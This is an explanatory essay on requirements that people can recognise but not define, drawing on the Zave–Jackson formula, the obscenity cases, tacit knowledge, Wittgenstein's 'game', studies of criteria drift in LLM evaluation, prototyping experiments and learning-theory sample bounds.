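# Specifying systems by recognition: requirements that people can judge but cannot write down

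## What does it mean to specify a system by recognition?

To specify a system by recognition is to use people's judgments of its results in place of a written rule. Engineers usually prefer a written rule. For example, a carmaker may require that a new car stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres, which anyone can check by measuring the distance on a test track. The carmaker may also require that the car brake for pedestrians, but to test this, somebody has to judge whether whatever was in front of the car was a pedestrian. This is easy for an adult on a zebra crossing, but takes some thought for a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child on a toy tractor or a road worker standing waist-deep in a manhole. Most people could decide each of these cases without being able to state the rule behind their decisions.

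A requirement is recognition-based when the person who holds it can judge cases but cannot state a rule that decides them all. Clients tend to express such a requirement as "I'll know it when I see it", which software engineers shorten to IKIWISI. The phrase has a bad reputation among engineers because they have to start building before the client has anything to judge.

### Requirements, specifications and checks

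A requirement is what the people who want a system need it to bring about in the world. A specification states how the system must behave, exactly enough that people can build the system from it and check the result against it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the difference with a lift. Passengers require the lift to come to their floor. The computer that controls the lift can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so its specification can mention only those actions and readings. Facts about the equipment connect these to what the passengers want. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. If the computer cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will therefore stop a quarter of an inch below the floor, which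 is close enough.

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it means checking that it does what its users need. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, pairs the two with the questions "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" The buyer accepts or refuses delivery based on the result of an acceptance test. For the stopping distance, that test can consist of verification alone. For the requirement about pedestrians, the test has to include somebody's judgement, and some contracts go further and make acceptance of the whole delivery depend on the buyer's satisfaction.

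### The Zave–Jackson formula

Jackson worked out the general form of the lift argument with Pamela Zave, then a colleague at AT&T Bell Laboratories, in a line of papers that by Zave's account began in 1992. Its usual notation is

D, S ⊢ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions (what is true of the world whatever the machine does), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails": R must follow from D and S by reasoning alone, with no further knowledge of the world. For the car's stopping distance the three parts might be these:

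- R: the car stops from 100 km/h within 40 metres of the point where the driver floors the brake pedal.
- S: whenever the pedal sensor reads full travel, the controller commands full brake pressure within 0.1 seconds.
- D: the sensor reads full travel when the driver floors the pedal, the brakes bite as soon as the command arrives, and the tyres then slow the car by at least 10.5 metres per second every second.

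A speed of 100 km/h is 27.8 metres per second. The car travels at most 2.8 metres before the brakes engage. It then needs v²/2a, the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, to stop. This is just under 37 metres, for a total of about 39.5 metres, so R follows. On a wet road where the tyres allow a deceleration of only 7 m/s², the same car needs about 58 metres. The controller has still met its specification, but the requirement has failed because an assumption about the tyres was false. Jackson counts such failures as errors in the requirements work, since the programmers implemented the specification correctly.

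The outcome can also be wrong when the assumptions are true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to pull away. No sensor can detect that intention, so the requirement becomes that the handbrake release when the engine speed rises. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so turning it on while parked with the engine running can release the handbrake. Engine speed was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real standard. The difference between what people intended and what they wrote down or tested is a specification gap.

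In the pedestrian case, we cannot even state the argument's premises, S and D. The car's computer receives camera images, which are grids of brightness values. S would have to read "whenever the image has property P, command the brakes", and D would have to include the claim that images have property P when, and only when, a pedestrian is in the car's path. Nobody can write P down. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about picking out stop signs.

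One of Jackson's lift examples has the opposite problem. A customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. That rule is easy to write, but an ordinary lift can't follow it because its equipment can't tell passengers apart. A camera image, by contrast, usually contains enough information for a person to decide at a glance, but we have no written rule for making that decision.

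### Where definitions run out

Even if somebody found P, the carmaker would still have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, because P has to match something. The carmaker could define the word, but Jackson explains that definitions rely on other terms, and that the chain has to stop at "ground terms", which people apply directly to the world. For example, "aunt" and "second cousin" reduce to "male", "female" and "parent". Those three reduce no further, so a reader has to be able to tell who is whose parent.

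*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) specifies a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. It starts with a short list of informal descriptions that let a reader recognise each kind of event, such as a visitor pushing the barrier or a valid coin going into the slot. All the formal work comes later and depends on that list.

Every requirement depends on recognition, even the 40-metre stopping distance, since somebody has to see where the car stopped. Requirements differ in how well people agree on what they see. Two people with tape measures will rarely disagree about a stopping distance. Jackson advises admitting as ground terms only things that allow "sufficiently reliable and unambiguous recognition", and distrusting everyday nouns. In an airline system, for example, it may be unclear whether "flight" includes a cancelled flight. Jackson observes that it may be unclear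 whether one car hit another in a traffic incident, but never whether somebody hit a particular key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to remove the doubt. Dictionaries are not much help with everyday nouns. In *CSE584*, a set of lecture slides, Notkin (1997) counts 15 definitions of "dog" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, totalling about 11,000 words.

The advice works well at the zoo because the customer cares about payment and entry, and coins and barriers correspond closely to both. It works badly for the word "pedestrian". A carmaker could replace the word with "an upright object more than a metre tall, moving at less than 10 km/h", which people could apply reliably. But this definition would no longer capture the requirement, because the car would brake for a swinging gate and drive on towards a crawling toddler.

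### What the standard demands

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), is an international standard and the main reference for writing requirements. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions, with a note that the expression should be "very specific, precise and unambiguous". By this definition, a need that nobody can put into words is not yet a requirement. Jackson's broader usage suits the present subject better because it counts such needs as requirements.

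The standard also sets out the characteristics of a good individual requirement. The most relevant here is verifiability, and Modern Requirements, a software vendor, gives "user-friendly" as an example of wording that lacks it. INCOSE includes verifiability in its own list of nine characteristics, defining it as wording that lets engineers verify the result "to the approving authority's satisfaction". INCOSE also lists being unambiguous, which means that everyone the requirement is meant for can read it in only one way. Its more detailed rules require a glossary entry for every term and measurable performance targets.

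The stopping-distance requirement is easy to verify once somebody adds the state of the road. "Brake for pedestrians" can't be verified as written. An engineer can easily replace "brake" with "stop at least one metre short, from any speed up to 50 km/h", but "pedestrian" is harder to define. As long as two competent testers can disagree about whether the figure in the manhole was a pedestrian, they can disagree about whether the car passed, so the requirement is too ambiguous to verify.

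INCOSE's wording leaves room for a way around this. The carmaker could define a pedestrian as whatever three out of five members of a named panel say is one. If the approving authority accepts the panel, testers can verify the car to that authority's satisfaction. But the programmers still have no P, and they cannot put the panel inside the car. Builders need a specification to know what to build, and testers need one to know what to pass. Testers can use a judge's verdicts directly, but builders get only examples from them.

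### From the Supreme Court to software

The U.S. Supreme Court had the same trouble defining obscenity in 1964, when it reversed the conviction of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Ohio who had shown Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. Six justices voted to reverse, but no opinion gathered more than two votes. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Constitution let governments punish only "hard-core pornography", and doubted that he could define it. He added the now-famous phrase "But I know it when I see it", and said that this film was not hard-core pornography. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity. Justice John Harlan, also dissenting, thought that everything depended on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges".

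For some years the Court's practice came close to Stewart's sentence, though the sentence was never its rule. The justices could not agree on a test, so from 1967 they overturned a conviction whenever at least five of them, each using a personal test, found the material protected. They decided 31 cases this way. According to an excerpt from *The Brethren* in *Regulation of Obscenity*, a teaching page from UMKC's law school, several justices and most of the clerks watched the films together, and the clerks would call out Stewart's line.

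In *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the U.S. Supreme Court had become a censorship board "subjectively judging each piece of material brought before us". A majority now agreed on a written test for obscenity. It replaced a 1966 formula that required prosecutors to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value", a burden Burger called virtually impossible to meet. Under the new test, a jury asks whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or morbid, interest in sex; whether it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and whether, as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

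The *Miller* test still applies. It narrowed the range of material left to people's judgment but did not eliminate that judgment. A cinema owner can read the statute's list of conduct before booking a film, but nobody can look up whether the film is patently offensive or has serious value, so jurors have to see it to decide.

Justice William Brennan, who had written several of the Court's earlier opinions on obscenity, concluded on the same day that no wording could define it adequately. In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, he conceded that the justices might know obscenity when they saw it but found them "manifestly unable to describe it in advance". Stewart joined Brennan's dissent, which objected mainly to the lack of fair notice about what was illegal. Case-by-case verdicts settle matters between the parties, but a bookseller has to decide what to stock before any verdict exists. An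 engineer building to a client's taste similarly has to decide what to build before the client judges it, though the engineer risks money rather than prison.

Software engineers saw "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI) as a threat to their contracts, because a client who has to see the product before judging it cannot honestly sign off a complete description at the start. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, recalled a time when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming, and had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. Boehm thought IKIWISI, ready-made commercial software (COTS) and rapid technical change had unsettled this "old airtight requirements approach". The demand for testability nevertheless remains in the 2018 standard and INCOSE's 2023 guide.

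### Three situations behind one phrase

People say "I'll know it when I see it" in at least three situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

Often the client has not thought the matter through. In O'Reilly's *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter from a textbook on software requirements, an analyst asks a colleague, Sharon, what a new chemical-tracking system should do for the purchasing department. Sharon cannot describe it but says she will know it when she sees it. A prototype, meaning a rough early version, gives her something to react to. Her reactions are not yet a standard, because she is still forming her view and cannot judge cases dependably. Strictly speaking, then, she does not have a recognition-based requirement, and a team that treats her first approval as final may well build the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Requirements change*, from another textbook,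 describes the same thing happening in large systems, where people's understanding of the problem keeps changing during the work.

A client can also know what they want but be unable to put it into words. For example, a test driver might reject some brake pedals as spongy and pass others, and give the same verdict when she unknowingly tests the same car again. Engineers who record pedal force and travel across fifty cars may find that she rejects every pedal that sinks past a certain depth before the brakes engage. If so, she was following a rule all along, and the engineers can write it into the specification and use a gauge to check it instead.

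Other requirements have no underlying rule to find. Brennan believed this of obscenity, for which "no one definition, no matter how precisely or narrowly drawn", could cover all situations. Jackson comes close to saying the same of the physical world, where any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Interviews and prototypes will produce more verdicts on such requirements, but the verdicts will not converge on a boundary, because none exists until somebody draws it. A regulator can draw one by declaring that road workers in manholes count, but that would be a new decision, and other regulators could reasonably decide otherwise.

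It is hard to tell whether judges are following a rule nobody has found or no rule at all. If the engineers find no pattern in the driver's verdicts on pedals, they may have measured the wrong thing. If judges agree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, on cases they have never discussed, they are probably responding to something regular, whether or not anyone can write it down. If careful judges still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, more measurement is unlikely to settle the question. The pedestrian requirement seems to include both situations. Judges will agree about the adult on the zebra crossing every time, and the only difficulty is that nobody can say how they do it. They may disagree about the child on the toy tractor, in which case someone has to choose which answer the system should give.

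## Why can people recognise what they cannot describe?

People who can recognise a pedestrian but not define one may know something they cannot put into words, or the word "pedestrian" may have no definition. In harder cases, such as the child on the toy tractor, they may have had no standard until they saw the case. Each explanation is true of some requirements.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea that people have knowledge they cannot express goes back mainly to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He called such knowledge tacit and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example was recognising a face. People can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but most cannot say which features they go by.

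In *Gestalt Epistemology*, Preston (2022) traces Polanyi's account to Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive wholes. On this account, someone who recognises a face attends to the face and is aware of the eyes and nose only as clues to it. Attending to the clues one at a time spoils the recognition, just as a listener who concentrates on single notes loses the tune. Polanyi concluded that the clues were "unspecifiable".

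Philosophers often test the idea on chick-sexing. Poultry farmers want to separate male from female chicks as soon as possible after hatching, when they look almost identical. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, reports that a newly qualified sexer, after four to six weeks of training, might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy. With years of practice, the rate rises to at least 1,000 an hour with 98 per cent accuracy. Some accounts imply that even the experts had no idea how they told the sexes apart.

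Thornton thinks this exaggerates the mystery. The sexers were looking for a difference in the chicks' genitals, and many learned it with diagrams they later stopped needing. They had to judge at a glance because handling the chick changed what they could see. The theory was therefore easy to state, but someone who had only read it could not yet sort chicks. Kojima, a farmer from Nagoya, read about the method and taught himself by practising on 60-day-old chicks, then 30-day-old ones, then younger ones.

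Chick-sexing is also an unusually convenient example because we can check the sexers' judgements once the chicks grow up, while we have no independent way to check a client's taste in brake pedals.

Polanyi went further and held that all recognition relies on clues people are not attending to. Thornton doubts this. There may be no informative answer to the question of how you recognise a patch of colour, and Polanyi could supply one only by saying that people have a kind of awareness of traces in their own brains. Preston likewise argues that Polanyi applied the theory to some problems that it suits less well than others. Thornton adds that people may attend closely to a clue but lack a word for it. Someone may recognise their raincoat by how the sleeve meets the shoulder, and be able to point to the place, without knowing any tailoring terms.

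This is encouraging for engineers, because a test driver who cannot define a good brake pedal can still press one and say "like this, but sooner". Her request is exact if the engineer is in the car and can tell what "this" refers to.

An argument the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made in 1945 implies that even a patient engineer could not turn all such knowledge into written rules. People can apply a rule well or badly, so applying it is itself a skill. If that skill consisted of knowing a further rule, they would need another skill to apply that rule, and so on without end. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two, gets as far as 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that this is going on in the same way. Repeating the instruction does not help. Most people never notice the problem with "add two" because they have had the same training and react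 to it alike. Jackson's ground terms, the words at which definitions have to stop, depend on the same shared training.

### Overlapping similarities

Polanyi assumed that people who recognise a thing know something about it, but Wittgenstein suggested that many ordinary words have no hidden definition to know. His example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) was the word "game". Many games have a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall cannot lose. Many have opponents, but patience has none. Chess and tennis take different skills, and some games are pure luck. Similar games share many features, but no single feature makes them all games. Wittgenstein compared them to members of a family, some of whom may share a nose and others a way of walking. He also compared the concept to a thread, which holds together because many fibres overlap, although none runs the whole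 length.

If this is right, a person who can't define "game" but gives examples and adds "and things like that" has said all they know about what a game is.

"Pedestrian" looks similar. The typical pedestrian is upright, on foot and going somewhere. But a toddler crawling across the road is not upright, somebody in a wheelchair is not on foot, and the road worker in the manhole is not going anywhere. Defining a pedestrian as "a person outside a vehicle" would cover the toddler and the road worker, but then somebody has to define "vehicle" and decide whether it includes a wheelchair or a toy tractor.

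Some philosophers think that Wittgenstein gave up too soon on defining "game". Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for instance, could walk over and drop the ball in the hole, but they agree to use clubs. The definition fits many games, but it has trouble with ring-a-ring o' roses, which Wittgenstein had listed as a game, since the children sing and fall down without overcoming anything. Anyone who adopts Suits's definition has to say that the children are not playing a game, and so is using a sharper concept than the common one. Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw such a boundary for a particular purpose, but he thought they could use the word perfectly well without it.

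Meyer (2012), in *Salad requirements, requirements salad*, points out that engineers often need to know only a thing's properties and the operations on it, and can leave its definition to the dictionary. A shop's software can sell games if it stores each game's price, age rating and number of players. The carmaker can't leave the definition of a pedestrian to the dictionary, because the car's braking depends on whether the thing ahead is one.

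### Standards that form while people judge

Sometimes people have no view about a case until they meet it. Lauenroth, in *What does it mean?*, describes a workshop in which somebody proposed requiring two department managers to approve any order above one million euros. Everybody agreed at once. A few minutes later, Lauenroth asked what should happen if a department manager placed the order, and the group argued for more than an hour. They had accepted a clear, written rule without having decided what they wanted. O'Reilly's chapter on changing requirements attributes such trouble to "wicked" problems, a term from the 1970s for problems that nobody can define completely.

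In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people's standards changing as they judged. The study looked at developers who build products on large language models. These developers have too many outputs to read, so they write automatic checks, and then need to know whether the checks agree with their own judgement. The researchers built a tool, EvalGen, to help them find out.

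EvalGen starts from the prompt, the developer's written instructions to a language model. GPT-4 uses the prompt to suggest criteria in plain English, such as a length limit, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short Python programs and others as prompts that ask a language model for a yes or no. Meanwhile, the developer gives sample outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those grades. Finally, it reports the share of bad outputs the checks catch and the share of good outputs they wrongly fail.

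Shankar and colleagues first tried the method on two sets of outputs that they had graded themselves. One set contained 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. Using only 16 grades, EvalGen chose four checks that caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions. An earlier tool, which took no human input on the criteria, used nine checks and caught 49 per cent. Both tools wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good descriptions. On the second set, summaries of medical conversations, both caught only a third of the bad outputs. The checks were therefore rough proxies even when a person had approved every criterion.

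Nine practitioners experienced in building such products then used EvalGen while thinking aloud. GPT-3.5 had to extract up to three well-known names ("entities") from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence, leaving out hashtags. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added new criteria when they came across unexpected kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

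Hashtags caused a similar problem. Some outputs left out "#Nike" but still listed "Nike", and one participant became unsure whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Two others had already decided, one that it was acceptable and the other that it wasn't. EvalGen gave them both the same check, which looked for the # character, so the check matched only one participant's grades.

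Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs and they discover those criteria by grading. Two participants graded several outputs before choosing any criteria, but the study found that people who began this way still refined their criteria later and went back to change earlier grades. The grades were also an imperfect record of judgement, since one participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

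Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent less than an hour each, most of them on a task the researchers had given them minutes earlier. Someone who had wanted a particular product for a year might have had firmer criteria. The researchers doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare the situation to a court, and liken one participant's remark that people "know a bad output when they see it" to Justice Stewart's opinion on obscenity.

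### Real change or a reaction to the outputs

When people add a criterion after an unexpected error, they seem to have discovered a requirement. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more ambiguous. The two participants may have realised that a stray common noun did no harm. Or they may have lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. In that case, they would have kept the strict criterion with a better model, and a criterion that changes to suit the model is not much use for testing it.

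Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected people's criteria before and after they saw any outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had been clients of a dietitian or had received tutoring. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for advice about breakfast, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers, each from a different company's model, and spent about fifteen minutes revising and adding to their criteria.

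Some of the additions were probably existing preferences that people discovered by reading the answers. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion that excluded both. She would presumably have objected to them the day before if asked. Other additions look more like reactions to the particular answers shown. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers had written any criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Experts and clients also started asking for the same things, often things that the answers already did. For example, after reading an answer that began by saying a certain cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say this right away.

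Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change was genuine and how much resembled overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Their experiment could not separate the two. Everybody saw the same three answers to a given prompt, so we cannot tell whether different answers would have led to different criteria. No group spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing answers. They still advise asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, which is sensible because experts cannot forget what they have seen, and the team can add criteria later.

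People's ratings can also change when the thing they are rating stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas in two rounds. The researchers tuned a language model to predict the first-round ratings, and the AI-generated ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But one human-written idea appeared unchanged in both rounds, and its rating rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each rater's drift, no lasting improvement remained. A team that shows a client a series of revised drafts could easily mistake this kind of drift for improvement, and should include an old draft in each round to check for it.

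Many tools for checking language models still require criteria at the start, according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring outputs. It adds that scoring requires people not only to discover criteria but also to combine them into rules that cover every case, including those where two criteria conflict.

### Specifying against prototyping

If people form standards by looking at results, teams should do better by building something early than by writing everything down first. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two approaches. In 1982 seven student teams at UCLA had ten weeks to write the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design specification along the way. The other three had to build a prototype and try it out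 by the midpoint. At the end Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt used each program themselves and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

| | Prototyping teams | Specifying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
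| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40 per cent less code and used about 45 per cent less effort than the specifying teams, but the total scores were almost equal. The prototyping teams' programs were easier to use and to learn. The specifying teams' programs did more and were better protected against crashes and lost data, and their designs were more coherent.

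This is roughly what we would expect if people need to see an interface before they can judge it. The teams could copy the formula for estimating costs from a book by Boehm, and it took up no more than 7 per cent of the code. Each team had to design its own user interface, which took up at least two-thirds of the code.

However, the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The students on the prototyping teams had an average of 53 months' programming experience, compared with 36 for students on the other teams, and more than twice as much experience with Pascal, the language they used. A program may also be easier to learn simply because it does less.

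Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested that thinking carefully about the problem a second time may matter most, and that a team does this whether it writes a specification or a prototype first. This explanation does not involve seeing, and it could account for the close total scores. It does not explain why the programs differed in ease of use, since on this view both groups thought the problem through twice.

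In 1990 Mathiassen and colleagues gave the same task to two teams at Aalborg University, who mixed specifications with prototypes according to where they saw the greatest risk. Their programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. Each score was higher than both UCLA averages for the same quality, but the Aalborg students had better computers and fewer competing courses, helped design the study and worked longer. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore put more weight on the balance between the scores. The teams had not sacrificed robustness for ease of use, or the reverse.

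### When a draft costs little

The UCLA teams spent hundreds of hours writing a small program. An AI coding tool can now draft a program of that size from a short description in less than a day. Showing people early versions was already normal practice in agile development. *Specify First or Build First?* describes agile development as releasing software in short iterations and using the early ones to draw new requirements out of users. With an AI tool, a team can fit several iterations into a week, so the old argument that prototypes cost too much is now much weaker.

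Reviewing drafts still takes as much of the client's time as before. EvalGen's grading screen has a button marked "I'm Tired", and its designers used only 16 grades per task in their own test because they thought it impractical to ask for 80 or 100 in one sitting. Participants in the 2026 study of dietitians and teachers needed about 25 minutes for one prompt and three answers, each far shorter than a program. A client who gets ten drafts a week will probably skim them and judge them poorly.

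An early draft can also settle questions that nobody meant to settle. Lauenroth's example is a system to warn drivers about low tyre pressure. Most people first think of a pressure sensor in each tyre, and every requirement they write is then about sensors. But a soft tyre has a smaller diameter and turns faster than the other three, so the car can also detect the problem by comparing how fast its wheels turn. The requirements for that system have almost nothing in common with the first set. When drafts take little effort, a team can build both and let the client compare them, but the drafts have to differ in substance. Szymanski and colleagues showed people answers from three companies' models, and the participants' criteria still drifted towards what was on the screen.

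If Berry and Wing were right, writing the first version used to force a team to think the problem through. Now the team can get a first version without that thinking, and looking at it won't necessarily make up for the loss. The UCLA prototyping teams' programs scored worst on robustness, which a client can hardly judge from a demonstration. An AI-written draft can likewise look finished and still lose data when two people save at once.

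### Gilb's case for numbers

Tom Gilb, a consultant who has written about software requirements for decades, would reject much of this discussion. He holds that any quality people care about can have a scale and a target. People who want a program to be easy to use must find some programs easier than others, or the wish would mean nothing. Ease of use therefore comes in degrees, which a scale puts in order. The measure may be crude, but it only has to be better than no measure. If client and builder disagree about what "easy" means, choosing a scale will reveal this in the first week, when resolving it takes an hour's argument, rather than at delivery.

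The drift study partly supports Gilb. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" could have used a scale from the start, such as the percentage of entities that are proper nouns. When they changed their minds, they would then have visibly changed the target, say from 100 to 80 per cent, and a colleague could have questioned it.

In *Competitive Engineering* (2005), Gilb sets out a notation for such requirements. For the cost-estimation program from the UCLA experiment, "easy to use" might become:

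- **Scale:** minutes that a software manager who has never seen the program needs to produce a correct estimate for a project with five components, without help.
- **Meter** (how to measure it): time twenty such managers before delivery and take the median.
- **Past:** 40 minutes with printed tables and a calculator.
- **Fail:** more than 20 minutes.
- **Goal:** 10 minutes.

The numbers are invented, but anyone with a stopwatch could check a program against them. The team can test every draft against the goal, and the buyer can refuse a program that takes 25 minutes. To write the entry, somebody had to decide who the users were and what they would be doing, which "easy to use" leaves open.

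The UCLA scorers defined ease of use more broadly, to include convenience, a clear and coherent interface, the absence of unexpected or needlessly restrictive behaviour, and a lack of frustration. A program that asked every user the same forty questions might well get a beginner to a correct estimate in ten minutes, but it would infuriate someone who used it every day and wanted to change one figure. A program could also meet the goal for median time even if nine of the twenty managers gave up, as long as the other eleven finished within ten minutes.

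Gilb would add more scales, such as the time an experienced user needs to change one figure and the share of beginners who give up. Both would improve the requirement, but to think of them, somebody had to picture a program that met the target and recognise that it was still not easy to use. Only the same kind of recognition can show whether the list of scales is complete.

Frustration can also be measured on a scale, if testers ask users to rate it from 1 to 7. The UCLA scores of 3.25 and 4.67 for ease of use were ratings of this kind. A contract can set a target for such scores, as Gilb wants, but they summarise users' judgements, so they are only as reliable as the users.

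Measurement scales help least when the hard part is deciding what something is. A carmaker can set a target of braking for 99.99 per cent of pedestrians, but testers still need somebody to say who counts as a pedestrian before they can work out the percentage.

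## What can a finite number of judgements establish?

Suppose the carmaker finds someone who can always tell whether the thing ahead is a pedestrian and never changes their mind. Real judges make mistakes and change their minds, but assuming a perfect judge shows the most that verdicts can settle. The carmaker can ask about only a finite number of cases, and the car will meet others.

### Counting the rules that still fit

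If everything on the road is described by ten yes/no features, such as whether it is upright, is moving or has wheels, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A complete rule classifies each combination as "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

The judge now gives verdicts on 200 different combinations. Each verdict halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves 2⁸²⁴, a number with 249 digits. For any combination the judge has not seen, exactly half of these rules give yes and half give no, because reversing a rule's answer on that combination produces another rule that fits all 200 verdicts. Without a further assumption, we can infer nothing from the verdicts about the other 824 combinations. Even after 1,023 verdicts, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the last combination.

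Most people would assume that the rule should give similar things similar answers. This assumption is reasonable, but it did not come from the verdicts, and it leaves open which similarities matter.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody observes it before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for the first emerald that miners dig up in 2030.

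Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before 2030, and otherwise green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

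Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions, such as "green", over words with no such record, such as "grue". That explains why people agree about emeralds, but a program that learns from camera images does not share their history with words and may generalize differently from the same examples.

Ordinary software has contained rules much like "grue". Many programs written before 2000 stored years as two digits and calculated ages by subtraction. In 1999 they correctly gave the age of somebody born in 1960 as 39, but in 2000 they gave it as minus 60. A tester who used only dates from 1900 to 1999 would not have found the error.

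### Assuming the form of the rule

Verdicts become much more informative if we assume the rule has a simple form. One such form is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "on the road, and alive, and not inside a vehicle". For each feature, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so ten features allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, conjunctions.

If the judge accepts one case as a pedestrian, only 1,024 conjunctions still fit, because the rule must either require each feature as it appears in that case or ignore it. Suppose the judge also accepts a second case that differs from the first in five features. The rule must ignore those five, so 32 conjunctions remain. The carmaker can then change the other five features of the first case one at a time and ask about each result. If the judge rejects a changed case, the rule requires that feature's original value.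 Seven verdicts on well-chosen cases are therefore enough to find the rule, whereas without the assumption even 1,023 were too few.

The assumption may be false. If the judge counts people on foot and people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, a conjunction cannot require either feature, so it will also count a passing cyclist as a pedestrian. The team will discover this only if somebody asks the judge about a cyclist. If "pedestrian" works the way Wittgenstein thought "game" does, no conjunction will match the judge's use of the word.

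Teams often cannot choose their cases so carefully, so they collect whatever turns up and have a program find a rule that fits. A standard result in learning theory shows how many examples are enough. Let H be the set of rules under consideration, |H| the number of rules in it, and m the number of examples. Assume that H contains the right rule and that the examples are drawn independently at random from the mix of cases the car will meet in use.

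Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of that mix. The probability that a bad rule agrees with the judge on one random example is less than 1 − ε. The probability that it agrees on all m is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains at most |H| bad rules, the probability that any of them survives is less than |H|e^(−εm). To keep this no higher than a chosen small number δ, we need

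m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For the 59,049 conjunctions, ln|H| is about 11. If the carmaker wants at most 1 per cent error (ε = 0.01) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), it needs about 1,400 examples. That is more than the 1,024 possible combinations, so it would take fewer judgements to ask about every one. With twenty features there are more than a million combinations, but about 2,500 examples are enough. Without any assumption about the rule's form, the formula gives more than 70 million examples for twenty features.

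The formula gives numbers too large to be much use for neural networks. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives over two billion examples. Such networks often do well with far fewer, probably because training favours some rules over others. The engineers benefit from that preference without having written it down, so they cannot easily check whether it matches the judge's preference.

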